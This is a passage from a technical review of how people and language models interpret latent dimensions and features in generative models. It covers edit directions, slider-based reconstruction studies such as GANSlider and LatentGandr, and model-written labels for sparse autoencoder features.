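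Haas and colleagues found something similar in their face model, where swapping the h-space activations of two pictures exchanged features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. The starting noise determines the whole picture if the model has no prompt and adds no further randomness, but it has as many numbers as the picture, and edits based on it are less efficient. A few labelled examples were enough to find a smile direction in h-space, while a similar result from the starting noise took more than 200.

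Because the layers share the work, failing to find a direction in one of them is as inconclusive as a failed probe.

### Joint changes and missing combinations

As with steering a language model, a successful edit shows that the output responds to a direction. Further tests are needed to show that the direction's name is accurate, especially if other properties change as well. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or on city streets. They suggest that this reflects the backgrounds in car advertisements. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, and the extreme male end of one face edit seemed to place the person in front of a microphone.

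If an age edit adds glasses, there are at least three possible causes. The generator may have learned from its training pictures that age and glasses go together. It may instead represent them separately, and the fitted direction mixes them because more of the old faces used to find it wore glasses. Or the classifier may rate a face as older just because it has glasses. An analyst can refit the direction on a set of faces in which equal shares of the old and young wear glasses, and have people or a different classifier rate the results. If age and glasses still change together after both checks, the generator is the most likely cause.

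Some edits work only from certain starting points. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the "wrinkles" direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and lipstick edits did little to male faces. Together, the "masculine" and "adult" edits could produce every combination except a masculine child. A traversal that starts from an adult face would miss these failures, and so would an average over many faces if few were children.

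An analyst can reduce the effect of selection by drawing the starting codes at random, fixing the step sizes in advance and reporting how often the edit works. The steps should stay within the range that the codes or activations normally cover. Finding out whether people understand the resulting traversals requires separate tests with people.

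## Studies of whether people can read latent dimensions

Researchers usually judge traversals of their own models and know which change to look for, so their judgments don't show whether anyone else could understand the same dimensions. Ross and colleagues tested this with a task they call interactive reconstruction, in which people use the latent numbers to produce a particular picture.

### Matching a target with sliders

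The task works as follows:

1. The program draws two codes and decodes them. One picture is the starting point and the other is the target.
2. The participant gets one unlabelled slider for each latent number. Moving a slider immediately changes the starting picture.
3. The screen shows how closely the two pictures agree, as a percentage. For the synthetic data, the participant has to reach 90%, and may skip the target after 30 seconds of active trying.

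For dSprites, the disagreement between the current picture $x$ and the target $x'$ is

$$d(x,x') = \frac{\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|}{\sum_i \left(|x_i| + |x'_i|\right)}.$$

If both pictures show a white square 10 pixels wide, but one square is a single pixel too far to the right, each square has 10 pixels outside the other. The disagreement is then 20/200 = 0.1, which is just good enough. A participant therefore has to get every visible factor nearly right.

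The other synthetic data set, Sinelines, contains curves that add a straight line to a wave:

$$x_t = z_1t + z_2 + z_3\sin(z_4t + z_5).$$

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each data set, Ross and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders control the true factors. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Thirty did the reconstruction task, 15 on each data set, and the other 60 did a control task. Everyone worked with all three models in random order. The table shows the average share of targets that people matched in the task and how difficult they rated it, from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard).

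| Model | dSprites: matched | dSprites: difficulty | Sinelines: matched | Sinelines: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.15 | 6.9 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| VAE | 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| True factors | 0.75 | 4.2 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

The models rank in the same order as they do on the DCI and MIG disentanglement scores. As far as Ross and colleagues knew, nobody had compared these scores with human understanding before. After they corrected for running 435 statistical tests, the gap between the autoencoder and the true factors in the share of targets matched remained significant on both data sets, but the VAE's differences from the other two did not.

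The two VAEs had the same DCI score, 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE nearly as easy as the true factors. Think-aloud sessions with three students suggest why. One student named all five sliders on the first question when they controlled the true factors of dSprites. With the VAE, the same student found that two sliders moved the shape diagonally and had to experiment to combine them. The mathematics of VAEs does not rule out this mixing of horizontal and vertical position. With the Sinelines VAE, another student quickly found separate sliders for slope and height.

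Participants can match a target without understanding the sliders, by moving one at a time until the agreement percentage stops rising. Several people did this when the sliders made no sense to them, and one said it took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. Models that can produce fewer different pictures might also be easier to match by luck. This can't explain the Sinelines result, though, because the true-factor model there reproduces every curve exactly and still did best.

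### The names people gave to sliders

Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose underlying factors nobody knows. They lowered the required agreement to 75% and recruited 105 people, 15 for each of seven models. When the models had five continuous latent dimensions, people matched 38% of the targets using the plain autoencoder, 40% using a VAE and 62% using a β-TCVAE. They did best, at 73%, with a partly supervised β-TCVAE trained with the digit's label as an extra entry in its code. This let participants choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with the sliders.

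These averages include only people who matched at least one target. With ten latent numbers, this rule and the other checks kept 88% of participants for the partly supervised model but only 42% for the autoencoder. Some of those excluded had failed to notice the buttons, but many had probably given up, so the autoencoder's real results were likely worse than its average.

In separate sessions, ten students thought aloud and typed names next to the sliders. Five of them worked with the five-number models. Four of the autoencoder's sliders got one name each ("791", "thickness", "rotate" and "stretch"), and the fifth got none. For the partly supervised model, four people independently named the digit selector "number", "digit" or "class", and most of the names for another slider described rotation or skew. The β-TCVAE's sliders got names like "0-1" and "3-5-6", which suggests that these sliders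 changed the digit itself along with its style.

When people independently give a dimension similar names, that is good evidence that it has a visible meaning. But the clearest agreement was about the digit selector, whose meaning came from labels the researchers supplied. People were less consistent in naming the sliders that the model had learned without labels. One person called one of these sliders "up", and another called it "Widthish".

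The partly supervised model's completion rate barely changed when the number of latent dimensions rose from five to ten, and was 0.71 with ten. But the students' agreement that they understood many of the dimensions fell from 3.6 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. People may therefore still match about as many targets even as they start to understand the dimensions less well.

### One dimension at a time

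The control task, done by 60 people, was closer to reading a figure in a paper. They saw one picture and guessed whether a single latent number was low, medium or high, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. As an aid, they saw either traversals in five rows of seven pictures or eight example pictures for each of the three levels. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the four versions, including values from the appendix to Ross and colleagues' paper.

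| Data and pictures shown | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| dSprites, examples | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines, examples | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

If this task measured readability, the true factors should do best every time. They did only slightly better than the autoencoder with dSprites traversals, and clearly worse with Sinelines examples. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

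People's impressions were no more informative. After seeing dSprites traversals, they rated the statement "The dial makes sense" 3.4 out of 5 for both the autoencoder and the true factors. Yet people who used that autoencoder's sliders matched only 15% of their targets.

Ross and colleagues traced the failure to several causes. The students who thought aloud during this task soon stopped trying to work out what a dimension meant and looked for the most similar picture instead. This was sometimes trivially easy with the autoencoder on Sinelines, because its examples of high and low values had little variety. A participant could recognise another "high" curve by its resemblance to the examples, even when the dimension changed slope, amplitude and phase together.

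Some true factors were hard to judge for reasons unrelated to readability. A rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn, although the correct answers are "low" and "high". The phase of a wave has the same problem. A wave's frequency is nearly invisible when its amplitude is small. With an amplitude of 0.1, changing the frequency can't move any point on the curve by more than 0.2. Accuracy was close to chance for some of these factors and close to 100% for shape, size and slope.

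The layout of the traversals also affected how well people did. They struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moves in the same direction as the row of pictures, but almost always got vertical position right.

The control differs from the slider task in several ways. It varies one dimension at a time, separates the question from the helpful pictures and gives feedback only after each answer. Ross and colleagues chose these features because they expected them to hinder understanding. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of these differences makes the sliders work better, and a static test that asked people to name the factor might have worked better than one that asked about low, medium and high values.

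### Traversal pictures as proof

Many papers still rely on traversals. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) describes them as a common way to investigate what latent variables mean, and *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) uses them to judge the disentanglement of its VAEs. The second paper extends each traversal to 1.5 times the lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images, so the images at the ends can come from values the encoder never produced for that batch.

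A traversal can be good evidence against a claim of disentanglement. In the 2024 paper, one model was supposed to keep the digit and its rotation separate, but changing the rotation turned some 5s into 0s and 6s. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports models that scored almost perfectly on an early disentanglement metric. Inspecting their traversals showed that they had generally learned only two of the five factors well, and even those might have been entangled.

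A clean-looking row is much weaker evidence that a dimension is readable. It starts from only one code and usually comes with the name the author gave the dimension, so readers only have to agree that the name fits. The control task suggests that people may find a dimension sensible without being able to use it. Researchers would have a stronger case that their dimensions are readable if they withheld the names and tested whether newcomers could reach a target with the sliders, or at least independently chose the same names.

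### Faces and wild animals

Ross and colleagues tested groups of only 15 people, on small, simple images and curves with at most ten continuous latent dimensions. They expected models with tens or hundreds of dimensions to overwhelm people. Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, found signs of strain with far fewer. They had 138 people recreate StyleGAN2 faces using between one and ten sliders, which controlled the leading principal components of the model's codes. The screen showed no agreement percentage, so participants couldn't succeed just by moving the sliders to raise it.

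Each additional slider increased the number of adjustments by an estimated 19% and made the final face less like the target. It also cut the odds of a better interpretability rating by 34%. At that rate, the odds with five sliders are about a fifth of the odds with one. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. The number of sliders may not account for all of the extra difficulty, because each new slider also controlled a lower-ranked component and moved the target farther from the starting face.

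In half the tasks, each slider had a strip of five preview pictures, in effect a small traversal, that changed whenever the participant moved another slider. People made fewer adjustments with the previews and overshot the target less often. But Dang and colleagues found no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate, and no significant improvement in how interpretable people found the sliders. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels.

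Other evaluations rely more on participants' own judgement. In *GANravel* (2023), for example, people rated how well they had separated a GAN's directions. Such ratings help in designing software, but the control task gives reason to doubt that a feeling of understanding is enough to show that people understand.

The more recent *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the dimensions themselves by dividing the latent space into overlapping neighbourhoods and running PCA separately in each. The user picks a neighbourhood from a map and explores grids of pictures whose two axes are principal components. On codes for wild animals, six local components gave a smaller reconstruction error than eight components from PCA on the whole space.

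This better fit didn't clearly help people. In a pilot study, 15 students recreated the same six animals with LatentGandr and with GANSlider's preview sliders. Accuracy was similar, but participants needed more interactions and more time with LatentGandr. They liked it for choosing a starting point and preferred the sliders for fine adjustments. They found both interfaces slightly hard to understand, particularly when one control changed several features. Li and colleagues argue that the distance measure understated how close some of LatentGandr's pictures looked to the target. Independent raters could have checked this.

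### Labels written by language models

If people struggle to name dimensions, or there are too many to inspect, a language model can name them instead. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models*, tried this on VAEs trained on dSprites, Shapes3D and MNIST. They gave GPT-4-vision a traversal of 11 pictures and sampled several descriptions. If the descriptions were similar enough, they kept the most typical one. Otherwise the program reported that there was no clear explanation.

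Under this rule, a row that people judged to have a clear pattern got a higher consistency score than a row they judged unclear about 97% of the time. However, the published rates are consistent with 49 of the 54 rows being clear, so the test probably included only about five unclear ones.

It is less certain that the descriptions were correct. The researchers used automatic measures of text similarity to compare them with descriptions by two human annotators. On one measure, GPT-4-vision scored 0.875 for the ordinary VAE trained on Shapes3D. Another system, InstructBLIP, scored 0.843 even though it often just repeated the instructions, so a high score on this measure doesn't establish that a description is correct.

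GPT-4-vision also typically named only one factor when a dimension mixed several. This is a more serious problem, because someone who read only the label would think the dimension controlled just that factor. Newer models would probably make fewer visual mistakes, but people would still need to check their labels for missing factors.

*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) adds the generative model's assumptions to the prompt. For a VAE meant to be disentangled, the prompt states that two rows of pictures show the same pattern of change despite other variations. This may help if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, the labelling model starts from a false claim that its label might otherwise have helped to test.

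### Features inside large models

For large models, researchers have mostly compared human and machine judgements of single features, often from sparse autoencoders. The results depend heavily on the question asked. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a language model separately judged 723 candidate features. The language model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The language model accepted 75% of the features the psychologists considered valid, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the features it accepted.

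Agreement was higher on broader questions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two human annotators relabelled 11% of those it had called semantic. These types are too broad to show what a particular feature means.

*C²R* (2026) tests GPT-5-mini as a judge that uses a feature's description to predict when the feature will be active. Three people made the same kind of predictions for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. This supports using GPT-5-mini in place of human judges for that task, but human and model predictions could match even when the description is wrong.

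People can judge image features without descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), annotators compared the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each of two features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Like the control task, this tests whether pictures look alike, so a feature could pass without anyone knowing what it does in the model.

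No published study appears to have given people sliders for a large language model's internal directions and measured whether they could reach a target text. Such a test would need a small set of directions, because people can't work with thousands of sliders, and a measure of text similarity that matches what readers notice. Choosing a similarity measure was hard even for handwritten digits. Eight of the ten students who thought aloud in the MNIST sessions complained that the agreement percentage didn't match how similar the pictures looked.
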